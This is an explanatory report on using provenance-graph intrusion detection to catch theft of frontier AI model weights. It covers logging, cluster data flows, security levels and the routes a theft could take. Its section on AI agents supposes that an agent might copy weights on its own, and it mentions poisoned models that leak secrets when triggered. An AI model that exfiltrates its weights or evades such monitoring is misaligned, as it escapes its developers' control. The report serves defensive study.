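# Provenance-graph intrusion detection on cloud hosts as a way to detect the theft of frontier model weights

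## What a provenance graph is and what stealing model weights means

A provenance graph records which programs ran on a computer, which files they read or wrote and which network connections they used, and links these events into chains of cause and effect. Over the past decade, security researchers have built intrusion detectors that use these graphs, mostly to catch advanced persistent threats, meaning intruders who work slowly and stay hidden for long periods. Research papers call these detectors provenance-based intrusion detection systems (PIDSs), and a plainer name is provenance detectors.

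Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, have a particular reason to worry about quiet intruders, because anyone who copies the files containing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model. It is unclear whether events recorded on a company's computers can reveal such a theft, even when the thief imitates ordinary work. There appears to be no published test of a provenance detector on an AI training cluster or on weight theft, so any answer must be inferred from tests on other machines and other attacks.

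### Events on a host

A host is a computer or virtual machine with its own operating system. A process is a program running on a host. A process can calculate on its own, but it can reach a disk or a network only through requests to the operating system, called system calls. Some system calls open, read or write a file. Others start a new process or send data through a socket, which is the host's end of a network connection.

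Operating systems can record these calls in an audit log. *Kairos* (2023), a paper on a provenance detector of the same name, lists Linux Audit and Windows event tracing among the usual sources of these logs. *Threat detection and investigation with system-level provenance graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reduces every event to four parts: the subject that acts, the object it acts on, the time and the operation. *ProGQL* (2025), a query system for investigating attacks, sorts events by their object into process events, file events and network events. None of the four parts holds the data itself. An entry can show that a program read a certain file, and the file's name may hint at what was in it.

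### A graph with five nodes

Software turns a log into a graph by making each process, file and network connection a node, and each event between two of them an edge. *No Data?* (2025) describes a scheme in which a process node is typically named by its command line, a file node by its full path and a network node by its IP address. Each edge usually includes the type of system call and a timestamp (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, *PIDSMaker*, 2026).

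In an invented example from a training run, the five nodes are a data file, a training process, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), a copying program and a connection to a storage server. Four events join them, shown as arrows in the direction the data flows.

| Time | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The training process reads the data file | data file → training process |
| 13:00 | The training process writes a checkpoint | training process → checkpoint |
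| 17:30 | The copying program reads the checkpoint | checkpoint → copying program |
| 17:31 | The copying program sends data to storage | copying program → storage connection |

Li and colleagues define causal dependency between events as follows. If one event is an edge from *u*₁ to *v*₁ at time *t*₁, and another is an edge from *u*₂ to *v*₂ at time *t*₂, the second causally depends on the first if *v*₁ = *u*₂ and *t*₁ < *t*₂. In the table, each event ends at the node where the next begins, and the events are in time order, so the four entries form one chain spanning more than eight hours.

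An analyst can trace the chain in either direction. Backward tracking from the storage connection leads to the copying program, the checkpoint, the training process and the data file. Forward tracking from the checkpoint leads to every program that read it and every connection those programs then used. The forward search is probably more useful for someone guarding weights.

The rule shows only that one thing could have influenced another. If the copying program had read twenty other files before 17:31, the graph would link all of them to the storage server, even if the program sent only one. On a busy host, these false links accumulate until almost everything appears to depend on everything else, which researchers call dependence explosion.

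Still, the chain is an improvement over the log. In the log, the four entries would be hours apart among a vast number of others. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of 70 petabytes of logs a year for a bank with 20,000 hosts, or about 3.5 terabytes per host. No single entry looks wrong either, because training programs write checkpoints all day and copying programs routinely open connections. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018) gives the example of an insider who runs a script to collect every document on a data server, then has to move the collection out over the network or onto an external drive. Each step may be allowed on its own. Detecting the theft requires connecting the collection to the transfer, and the graph records that connection as a path through processes, files and sockets. The path is there however long the insider waits between the two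 steps, provided the record goes back far enough.

### Known attacks and departures from normal

Once a chain is on record, a detector still has to judge whether it is malicious. Signature detection compares activity with stored patterns of known attacks. Li and colleagues credit it with few false alarms. However, people have to keep the patterns up to date, and an attack that nobody has seen before has no pattern to match. Anomaly detection models normal activity and flags departures from it, so it can catch new attacks but raises many more false alarms.

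Developers can train an anomaly detector without labelled attacks because the log already contains the answers it learns to predict. In the common design that Bilot and colleagues describe, the detector trains on harmless activity until it can predict details of ordinary events well, such as which type of system call joined two nodes. Once in use, it gives a high anomaly score to events it predicts badly and raises an alarm when a score passes a set threshold.

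Researchers need labelled attacks to test a detection system, and some published systems also rely on them earlier. Bilot and colleagues object that certain ways of setting thresholds or grouping suspicious items implicitly assume that an attack is present. These systems therefore need few or no labelled attacks before testing, which is a considerable advantage for detecting weight theft because the public record offers very few cases to learn from.

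The method assumes that intrusions go together with abnormal behaviour, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. They also claim that, if the recording is complete enough, the graph of an intrusion must differ from that of legitimate activity. They argue for this claim in a workshop paper but do not support it with measurements, and weight theft challenges it. In the five-node example, an ordinary backup and a theft could produce graphs of the same shape, with the same operations in the same order. The only difference might be the address of the storage server or the account that ran the copying program. Whether a detector would be sensitive enough to such a small difference has to be tested.

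### What a thief of weights takes

RAND (2024) defines weights as all the learnable parameters produced by training a model on massive datasets. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes and calls its exfiltration (unauthorised copying out of the systems meant to hold it) "non-trivial but possible". The thief gets the model's capabilities without the expert team, months of research or training costs, and can modify the model or build on it.

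According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two other things. One is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). By comparison, RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4.

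A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model's weights. The original stays in place, the copy works just as well, and the thief can duplicate it again. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but only because the model runs on servers the developer controls. It cannot monitor or shut down a copy running on someone else's hardware. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model that had "irreversibly leaked", and arguably a second. Its notes cite press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

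Later incidents are harder to interpret. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, gave new details of two intrusions from the previous month. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists incomplete model weights belonging to some customers among the things the intruders accessed. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the material more loosely as "datasets and other AI-related data". Access to part of a model's weights is serious, but it does not give an intruder a working copy.

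A company can guard its model weights by gathering them onto a few secured servers and monitoring who reads them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Audit logs will not record an engineer explaining a training method in person.

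### Copying a model and imitating it

Much of what the press and governments now describe as theft of AI models is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without copying its weights. Companies also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for imitators who often have only the other model's outputs and often break its terms of use by training on them. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that accuses Chinese companies of doing this "at an industrial scale" while granting that the technique itself is legitimate.

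Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to distillation by three Chinese laboratories. Distillation produces an imitation of the model. Toner told the Senate committee that it can help a rival speed up or skip parts of its own training but cannot take a model wholesale. It also doesn't require a break-in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) reports that the operators used manipulative prompts to draw out its models' hidden reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or compromising a database.

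Host monitoring probably can't distinguish distillation from normal use. During distillation, the process that serves the model receives requests and sends replies, as it does for every paying customer, so the provenance graph should look much as it does on any other day. The evidence is in the requests. Anthropic found the campaigns it reported through repetitive prompts, coordinated accounts and request metadata.

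Defenders can also interrupt distillation while it is happening, or make it less rewarding. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Such methods can't reduce the loss once an attacker has copied out a full set of weights.

### Four measures of a detector

Claims about detectors use four measures, which a small invented example can illustrate. Suppose a detector scores twelve items, which could be nodes in a graph. Two are malicious and score 0.9 and 0.4. The other ten are harmless, and one scores 0.7, one 0.6 and the rest 0.3 or less. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three items, one of them malicious. The table's last column keeps the two malicious items but assumes 10,000 harmless ones, with scores in the same proportions.

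| Measure | Meaning | 10 harmless items | 10,000 harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of malicious items that the detector flags | 1 of 2, or 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that it flags | 2 of 10, or 20% | 20% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 1 of 3, or 33% | 1 of 2,001, or 0.05% |
| AUC | Chance that a random malicious item scores above a random harmless one | 18 of 20 pairs, or 0.9 | 0.9 |

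AUC, short for area under the curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one malicious and one harmless item in which the malicious item scores higher. The example has twenty such pairs. The malicious item at 0.9 outscores all ten harmless items and the one at 0.4 outscores eight, so the AUC is 18/20, or 0.9. Random guessing would give 0.5.

Three of the four figures are unchanged in the last column, but an analyst now has to check 2,000 false alarms for every real one. Bilot and colleagues note that production graphs can reach millions of nodes and edges, so host data look much more like the last column than the one beside it. Bilot and Pasquier (2025) therefore put precision ahead of completeness in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They argue that once a detector catches some part of every attack, avoiding false alarms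 matters more than finding every node the attacker touched.

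## How weights move in an AI cluster and which thefts touch the host

False alarms are most likely where ordinary work resembles theft, and an AI cluster (a group of linked computers that train or run models) copies model weights all day. Training jobs write the weights to storage, other jobs read them back, and most of the copies cross a network. Most public accounts of this traffic come from engineers who want to speed it up, and they include useful detail.

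### Writing a checkpoint

A frontier model is too large for one GPU, the type of chip that does most of the calculation in training, so developers split it into pieces called shards and spread them over many GPUs. They usually save checkpoints in pieces too. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSpeed, a system for large training runs, produces hundreds to thousands of files for each checkpoint, ranging from a few megabytes to several gigabytes. Some teams save a checkpoint after every training step. The single edge from training process to checkpoint in the earlier five-node example therefore represents a burst of events on many hosts, and no single host's log would cover the whole save.

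A checkpoint contains the optimizer state as well as the weights. The optimizer state is a set of running averages that guide the next update, and a job needs it to resume training but not to run the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters at about 840 gigabytes, which works out to four bytes per parameter for the weights and eight for the optimizer state. A thief could take only the weights, a third of the checkpoint, and so move less data than the cluster does in a routine save.

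How developers send these files to storage affects what a provenance graph would contain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, recommends writing to a fast local disk and then copying to network storage in the background. It reports a measured speed of roughly 50 megabytes a second for network storage, at which a 152-gigabyte model takes about 50 minutes to copy. This background copy is an ordinary backup, but its provenance graph could match that of a theft.

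Other checkpointing designs leave fewer traces on the host. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a paper on models for robots and other physical systems, describes a setup in which each training process sends its shard of the checkpoint directly to object storage, a service that stores files and serves them over the network. The host's log would probably show only a connection to that service, so the provenance graph would have no file node for the checkpoint. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, recent changes in the memory of the training host and its neighbours, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. A copy in another host's memory also has no file node.

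A detector that identifies files by path could also mistake one file for another. *What Broke & Why* warns that inside a container (an isolated environment for running programs on a shared host), a path that appears to lead to shared network storage may really lead to the container's own temporary disk. Two containers can then hold different files under the same path.

### Reading it back

Checkpoints are harder to guard because jobs other than the ones that wrote them also read them. The best public evidence of this comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose AI platform has tens of thousands of GPUs. In *ByteCheckpoint*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2024) counted how often jobs on the platform needed a checkpoint "resharded", or divided up again to suit a different arrangement of GPUs. Over six months, this happened 1,870 times when pre-training resumed, 13,080 times when a model moved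 to another stage of training and 19,844 times when a job evaluated a model.

That is about 190 cases a day, and only about one in twenty involved resuming pre-training. The total number of reads was presumably higher, because a job whose GPU arrangement matches the checkpoint's needs no resharding. The platform trains image and video models as well as language models, and serves both cloud customers and ByteDance's own staff, so a company with a single flagship model may have fewer. Even so, evaluation alone would regularly give programs good reason to read checkpoints they did not write.

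ByteDance's earlier practice would have been even harder to tell from theft. Separate jobs downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new copy, which took about ten minutes on average for an evaluation. A thief would do nearly the same things but send the copy to an unauthorized destination. Wan and colleagues built a system that rearranges the shards during loading instead, so no extra copy is needed.

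Inference servers, which run finished models for users, also have to load the weights. Some serve more models than fit in GPU memory and repeatedly swap them in and out, according to Gossman and colleagues. When a model loads, many processes read their shares of the files in parallel, so a burst of reads is normal on these servers. Gossman and colleagues also tested a faster interface that bundles reads and writes into fewer system calls, which could leave fewer entries in the audit log.

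Researchers need access to the weights too. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives its users the full weights. Some of the experts it interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND also warns of forgotten copies, such as leftover checkpoints or a researcher's temporary duplicate, which a security team may not know it has to protect.

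An anomaly detector trained on this activity would learn that many programs read checkpoints and that large transfers are routine, so it would have to rely on finer details, such as the account or the destination, to spot a theft. But cluster jobs are mostly automated and repetitive, so their normal behaviour may be easier to learn than that of people at office computers. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger without a test on a training cluster.

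### Attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, drew on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. It groups attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defines five security levels, each meant to stop the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced both scales unchanged in July 2026. The table's last column lists what each level adds for monitoring or isolating the weights.

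| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Added at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | A log of which account accessed the weights and when |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A record of all sensitive interactions that nobody can edit, and controls on stray copies |
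| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Automated anomaly detection, plus manual checks of samples |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | Logs protected by hardware, and an alert for anything outside a small set of known behaviours |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

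In 2024, RAND judged the fifth security level to be out of reach. RAND introduces anomaly detection at the third level, so provenance detectors would fit into its scheme. However, its examples of anomalies at that level are mostly jumps in data volume, changed traffic patterns and unusually long connections, and none involve chains of processes and files. The fourth level has a much stricter rule that staff must be able to explain every communication in the logs, though RAND concedes that a company may not manage this for all its systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* instead relies on strictly separated systems and one-way hardware links.

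Companies choose which of these attackers to plan for. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It leaves out both state programmes that specifically target the company and "sophisticated insiders", who already have access to systems that process weights or can request it. Those insiders are best placed to copy weights with approved tools.

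At Anthropic, anyone who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expired automatically. An investigator could use these approvals to spot reads that had no matching request. They would help less against an employee who had a plausible reason and then misused the access.

### Where a theft would leave evidence

RAND lists 38 ways to attack, in nine categories:

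- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- recruiting or pressuring people

This order helps with planning defences, but different attacks can leave the same evidence. A phishing email, a bribe and a password left in public code can all end with a valid account reading a checkpoint.

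The next table therefore sorts thefts by which records would contain traces of them. Cloud account logs are the provider's records of what each account did, such as reading a stored file. Network records show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much. The entries are inferences from how weights move and what each kind of record normally contains, and they assume the company has turned on the relevant logging.

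| Theft | Host events | Cloud account logs | Network records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk copying by an unfamiliar program | Yes: the program's start, its reads and its connections | Only if it also uses cloud storage | Yes: a large transfer, perhaps to a new address |
| Copying by an authorised program or employee | Yes, but the events may match ordinary work | Yes if the files are in cloud storage, under a valid account | Yes, though perhaps only the destination is unusual |
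| Reading object storage with stolen cloud credentials | None if the thief uses an outside computer | Yes: the account, the files and the time | Perhaps at the cloud provider, but not on the cluster's network |
| Leakage through an inference server's normal responses | No distinct trace of the leak itself | None | The responses appear, but as ordinary traffic |
| Physical access | Little or none, perhaps a shutdown or a new device | None | None if the thief carries the data away |

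Bulk copying by an unfamiliar program is the most promising case for a provenance detector. Every step happens on a monitored host, and the graph would link the new program to both the checkpoint and the outgoing connection. If an employee uses the normal copying program, the graph has the same links, but they may all look routine. The detector would then depend on some unusual detail, such as an account that had never used that program on those files.

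A thief with stolen cloud credentials can copy the weights without touching the company's hosts. RAND cites dozens of administrator keys for Amazon's cloud that were found in public software packages. It also cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that gave wider permissions than intended. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, so that much data could include several sets of weights. If a thief took a key from a cluster host, the graph might record that step, but the copying would appear only in the cloud provider's logs. The access log that RAND requires at its lowest security level could therefore be more useful here than a sophisticated host detector.

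An attacker who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers have to let large volumes of data leave their data centres, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. As with distillation, the provenance graph would hardly change. The evidence would be in the text of the replies, so Rinberg and colleagues check whether the model would have produced that text. Host events might still reveal how the attacker took over the server.

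Physical theft can avoid all three kinds of record. RAND recounts a break-in at a Chicago data centre in which robbers incapacitated a guard and stole servers. If thieves remove a disk and read it elsewhere, the host records no read, although staff would probably notice the missing hardware. Door logs and cameras are better evidence of such a theft. Encryption, which RAND requires from its first level, may make the disk useless without the key.

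### AI agents inside the cluster

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in steps, often by running commands and writing code. Developers use agents for programming and research, so some agents may have legitimate access to systems that hold weights. RAND defines its attacker classes by people, months and dollars, which do not describe agents well. The closest match is probably the insider in the third class, who has few resources but valuable access.

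Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that AI systems can become routes of attack. A coding assistant might reveal restricted information to someone without permission to see it, or an adversary might tamper with training data so that a model later leaks secrets when triggered. Both examples concern the know-how behind models, but it is a modest inference that an agent with the right access could also copy weights. The events on the host could be identical whether an outsider hijacked the agent, an employee instructed it to steal the weights, or the model copied them on its own.

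An agent could carry out any of the thefts in the table except the physical one, and the evidence would depend on the route. Because agents have to act through software, the commands they run on a monitored host should appear in its log. But normal behaviour is hard to define for an agent that writes and runs new scripts all day, so an unfamiliar program is a weak warning sign. An agent that evaluates models may also have to read checkpoints as part of its job. If an agent works under an engineer's account, the log may not show which of them gave a command. Separate accounts for agents would at least remove that ambiguity.

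### How this differs from an ordinary intrusion

The intruders that provenance detectors were built to catch usually bring new software onto a host and connect it to an address the host has not used before. For example, RAND notes that the attackers in the global NotPetya attack and in attacks on the Sands casino company used a tool called Mimikatz to extract passwords from computers they had entered. Most organisations' computers have no ordinary reason to run such a tool, so a detector can flag it as new. The pattern does not always hold, as RAND's examples of running unauthorised code include some methods that introduce no new code.

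The breach of the password manager LastPass is perhaps a better guide to weight theft. Attackers installed a keylogger on an employee's home computer, which the company's host monitoring probably did not cover. They then used the captured password, which was valid, to reach sensitive material on the company's own systems. Someone who stole weights this way would fall under the table's second row if they worked through a company host, or the third if they went directly to cloud storage.

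Defenders of weights have an advantage over most users of these detectors because they know which files a thief wants. RAND also argues that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A detector could concentrate on the hosts that store weights and the programs that read them. This works best if few programs and people have access. RAND's third security level would keep weights in a small number of central locations and allow no more than 20 people to make copies. On a platform like ByteDance's, a company would have to apply similar control to about 190 resharded reads a day and an unknown number of other reads.

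## From operating-system events to a graph, and what the record misses

To check who reads a checkpoint, a company needs a reliable record of the reads. Collector software on each host captures events as they happen. A parser reduces each event to a subject, an action, an object and a time, and a graph builder merges all mentions of the same program, file or connection into one node. Most systems also prune the graph before storing it. Any of these steps can lose information, and tests of popular collectors have found that some lose most events before the graph is built.

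### Capturing and parsing events

The Linux audit system logs only the system calls an administrator has chosen. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Windows event tracing and a modified version of the Linux audit log to collect data from two commercial security services, with about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users.

Newer collectors rely on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, once the kernel has checked that they cannot crash it. Microsoft, citing performance and stability, has replaced the older audit system with an eBPF sensor as the event source for its Linux security product. CamFlow, a research system, takes its events from the points in the kernel where Linux decides whether to allow an access. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance*, by CamFlow's developers (Pasquier,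 Han and colleagues, 2018), argues that these points, with a few additions, cover every flow of information between the objects the kernel manages.

Parsing is harder than it sounds because most entries do not name the file they concern. When a program opens a file, Linux gives it a number, and later reads mention only that number. The parser has to remember what each number stands for in each process. In the invented example of a program that copies a checkpoint to a storage server, the entries might look like this:

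| Recorded call | Meaning after parsing |
|---|---|
| Open the checkpoint's path, result 7 | In this process, 7 now stands for the checkpoint |
| Read from 7 | checkpoint → copying program |
| Connect 8 to the storage server's address | 8 now stands for the storage connection |
| Write to 8 | copying program → storage connection |

If the collector drops the first entry, the reads from file descriptor 7 stay in the log, but the parser cannot link them to the checkpoint. The graph can then lack the edge between the checkpoint and the process that read it, which is the edge most needed to detect theft.

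For this reason, *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) logs system calls that open files or change these numbers, as well as those that move data, for a total of 80.

### What logging costs

Sekar and colleagues first tested existing collectors on a small two-core computer. One of their benchmarks imitates a mail server by creating, reading and deleting many small files. They slowed this benchmark until each collector lost less than 10% of events, then compared the collector's CPU time with the benchmark's. They also stopped the benchmark at random moments and counted the records that had not yet reached the disk. Sysdig, in the table, is a widely used monitoring tool.

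| Collector | CPU time, relative to the benchmark's | Log from a three-minute run | Records still in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | 654% | 26 GB | about 79,000 |
| Sysdig | 165% | 9 GB | about 52,000 |
| CamFlow | 362% | 41 GB | about 435,000 |

At full speed, CamFlow lost about 66% of the events that Sekar and colleagues could check. Linux audit lost none, but only because it made the benchmark run eight times slower.

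Pasquier and colleagues, who developed CamFlow, reported much lower overhead. Capture added 14% to the running time of the same mail-server benchmark and 2 to 3% to the time needed to unpack and compile the Linux kernel. According to Sekar and colleagues, running the benchmark at full speed gives a figure close to one that CamFlow's developers had published earlier, but that figure is misleading because CamFlow drops most events at that speed. An overhead figure is therefore hard to interpret without the loss rate.

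Sekar and colleagues' own collector, eAudit, has much lower overhead, mainly because it handles records in batches. On a 12-core machine, adding a record to the shared queue took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the program that writes the log took about 2.9. Doing both for every system call would take 3.7 microseconds, limiting a collector to a few hundred thousand calls a second, while a busy host can make millions. eAudit queues 100 records at a time and wakes the writer once every eight batches, which reduces the average time per call to 0.8/100 + 2.9/800, or about 0.01 microseconds. Its CPU overhead was 4 to 5% on the mail-server benchmark and on a script that repeatedly starts a small program, and it lost no events in any of seven benchmarks.

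That last result has only partly held up. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, ran the same seven benchmarks on virtual machines with 36 logical cores and found that eAudit lost between 0 and 5% of its log data. Sekar and colleagues had warned that machines with more than a dozen cores might need further design work. QuickLog2, a secure logger built on Linux audit, lost much more than eAudit, with losses of 31% when compiling the kernel and at least 90% in the other six tests.

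*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026), the most recent comparison, ran workloads with a known number of events, such as 50,000 new processes, and counted how many each tool recorded. SPADE, an established provenance system running on Linux audit, lost 91 to 99% of them while adding up to 13.4% in overhead. Reported losses for Linux audit thus range from none to almost all events, probably because the tests used different settings and loads, and Linux audit can either make programs wait or drop records when it falls behind. The study found no provenance system that builds the graph with both low overhead and low loss. eAudit came closest, but it only writes the log.

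Neither Sekar and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested a host with GPUs, so the overhead on a training cluster has to be inferred. It depends more on the number of system calls than on the number of bytes read. Reading the 840-gigabyte checkpoint described earlier in one-megabyte pieces would take 840,000 reads, about a twentieth of the calls eAudit handled each second in its heaviest test. The log of those reads would take up about 14 megabytes at eAudit's average of 17 bytes per record, or about 700 megabytes at the 850 bytes per record that Linux audit needs. Copying weights in bulk should therefore be easy to log, unless the same host is also making far more calls for another task, such as reading millions of small training files.

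### Deciding what counts as one node

A graph builder needs a rule for deciding when two log entries refer to the same thing. The public research datasets include identifiers for every process, file and connection, but a company that collects its own logs has to create them. Xiao and colleagues normally identify a process by its file path and process ID, and a file by its path alone. They identify a network connection by its domain name if there is one, otherwise by its web address, and if it has neither, by the IP addresses and ports at both ends.

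They then varied these rules on one dataset, from a Windows test machine on which they had installed a backdoor. The graph had 4,463 nodes when they identified connections by destination address alone, and 24,623 when they included port numbers. A computer usually picks a new port for each outgoing connection, so including ports can turn a daily upload to one server into a new node every day.

Accuracy changed too. The AUC of Magic, a detector that learns which types of nodes and events normally surround each node, ranged from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.81, even though the attack and the detector's design stayed the same. Two other detectors, Nodlink and Orthrus, varied by less than 10%. Magic is probably more sensitive because it ignores names and command lines and relies on the graph's structure, which the naming rule alters. Published accuracy figures for such a detector therefore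 apply to one way of building the graph, and a company that builds it differently may get quite different results.

Finer identities also add work for analysts. Nodlink correctly flagged 27,329 nodes in a cryptocurrency-mining attack that Xiao and colleagues studied, but these came from only 112 distinct entities because each run of the same program became a separate node.

If a process reads a file and later writes to it, the graph contains a loop in which each depends on the other. Pasquier and colleagues avoid this in CamFlow, which creates a new version of an object's node whenever the object receives new information after already passing some on. Later events attach to the new version. This removes the loops but adds many nodes. *vCause* (2026), a system for checking the results of log analysis, built versioned graphs of 716,000 and 25 million nodes from two research datasets.

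Versions would be useful for model weights. A training job may save each checkpoint over the last one under the same path, and without versions, a forward search from today's weights would start from the same node as a search from last week's. If the job gives every checkpoint a new path, each save adds a batch of file nodes that are new to any detector. A company could group those files under one name for the model, but it would have to write that rule itself. Containers in which the same path leads to different files would also need a rule, such as adding the container's identity to the path.

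The rule for defining network nodes involves a similar choice. If it is too coarse, an approved destination and an unapproved one may share a node. If it is too fine, routine transfers look new each time and set off false alarms.

### When everything seems to depend on everything

Long-running processes are the main cause of dependence explosion. Suppose a file service runs for a month, reads 3,000 files and then writes 2,000. As far as the log shows, any input may have gone into any output. Li and colleagues put the maximum at *m* × *n* possible flows for *m* inputs and *n* outputs, which here is 6 million. If the reads and writes were evenly mixed, about half of those flows would be impossible because the write came before the read. With perfect knowledge of what happened inside the process, the number could fall to *m* + *n*, or 5,000.

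If one of the 3,000 files was a checkpoint, a forward search from it would reach every file the service wrote afterwards and everything that followed from those files. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that such graphs sometimes have over a million edges. It also cites a survey in which managers responsible for commercial host-monitoring products wanted graphs with about 10 to 100 edges.

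Researchers have tried to recover what happens inside a process. Execution partitioning divides a long run into units of work, such as one pass through a program's main loop, and links inputs only to outputs in the same unit. Li and colleagues rate its runtime overhead as low and its accuracy as moderate, but developers usually have to modify the monitored programs or get help from their vendors, and the assumption that one loop handles one task does not always hold. Taint tracking follows data through the program's memory. It is the most accurate method in Li and colleagues' comparison, but it slows programs by a factor of two to ten or more. A third approach runs two copies of a program and compares their outputs to infer which inputs mattered, but few companies would pay for a second copy of a large training run.

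These methods would help less with model weights than with ordinary files. An inference server's replies depend on the weights, so even perfect tracking would link the checkpoint to every reply the server sent. The defender would still have to tell whether a reply was computed from the weights or contained a copy of them. The methods are more promising for file services and copying programs, which pass data along without computing anything from it.

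### Pruning and storing the graph

Estimates of log size vary widely. Li and colleagues say that one machine can easily produce more than a gigabyte a day. Sekar and colleagues estimate over 400 gigabytes a day for sysdig, assuming an average load one-tenth as intense as their mail-server test. Logs also have to be kept long enough to cover the time an intruder goes unnoticed, which averages 188 days according to a figure Li and colleagues cite. Keeping 400 gigabytes a day for that long would take about 75 terabytes per host.

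Compression saves space without discarding anything, but an analyst usually has to unpack the data before searching it. Graph reduction deletes events instead, which also makes searches faster. The method Li and colleagues call causality-preserving reduction keeps only one of fifty reads of the same file by the same program if nothing between the reads could change what depends on what. Backward and forward searches still return the same results. Sekar and colleagues report that this roughly halves the data, and that a later whole-graph method cuts what remains by about another factor of four.

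After this reduction, the graph no longer shows how often something happened. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025), a paper on storing provenance graphs, points out that ransomware detection depends heavily on file reads and writes that a reduction method may treat as redundant. Detecting weight theft would probably depend on them too. The reduced graph would still show that a program read a checkpoint, but perhaps not whether it read a few kilobytes to check the file's format or all 840 gigabytes. A company could exempt the files that hold weights from reduction, which should be practical if there are few of them.

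More aggressive methods delete whatever looks harmless. Sekar and colleagues object that these methods can misclassify part of an attack as harmless and erase it before anyone investigates. That would be a serious risk if a thief copied weights with approved tools.

### Gaps in coverage

A collector that never drops an event may still record too little about each one. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs rebuilt from the records of Carbon Black, a commercial host-monitoring product. Those records show when a program begins to access data, but not the individual reads and writes or when a flow of data ends, so the graph has to include every dependency that might exist. Such records could reveal that an unfamiliar program opened a checkpoint, but they would be little help in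 estimating how much data it took.

Memory-mapped files cause a similar problem. A program can ask the operating system to make a file appear as part of its memory, then use the contents without a system call for each read. Software that loads models can read weights this way. Sekar and colleagues include the request to map a file among the calls that eAudit logs, so its record would show that a program had mapped a checkpoint but not which parts it used. Pasquier and colleagues say that mapped files and shared memory are challenging to record exactly. CamFlow treats information as always flowing between a process and any memory it shares, which avoids missing real flows but adds false ones.

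AI clusters also have hardware that moves data with less involvement from the operating system. With remote direct memory access, a network card can read or write another host's memory directly. Direct GPU-to-storage transfer moves data between a storage device and a GPU without copying it into the host's main memory. Judging from how this hardware works, a system-call log would probably contain some of the steps that set up such a transfer, but it might not show each movement of data or its size. The benchmarks used by Sekar and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, which include file archiving, a web server and compiling the kernel, do not test this. A company would have to test its own hosts, and could compare their logs with records from the network and the storage system.

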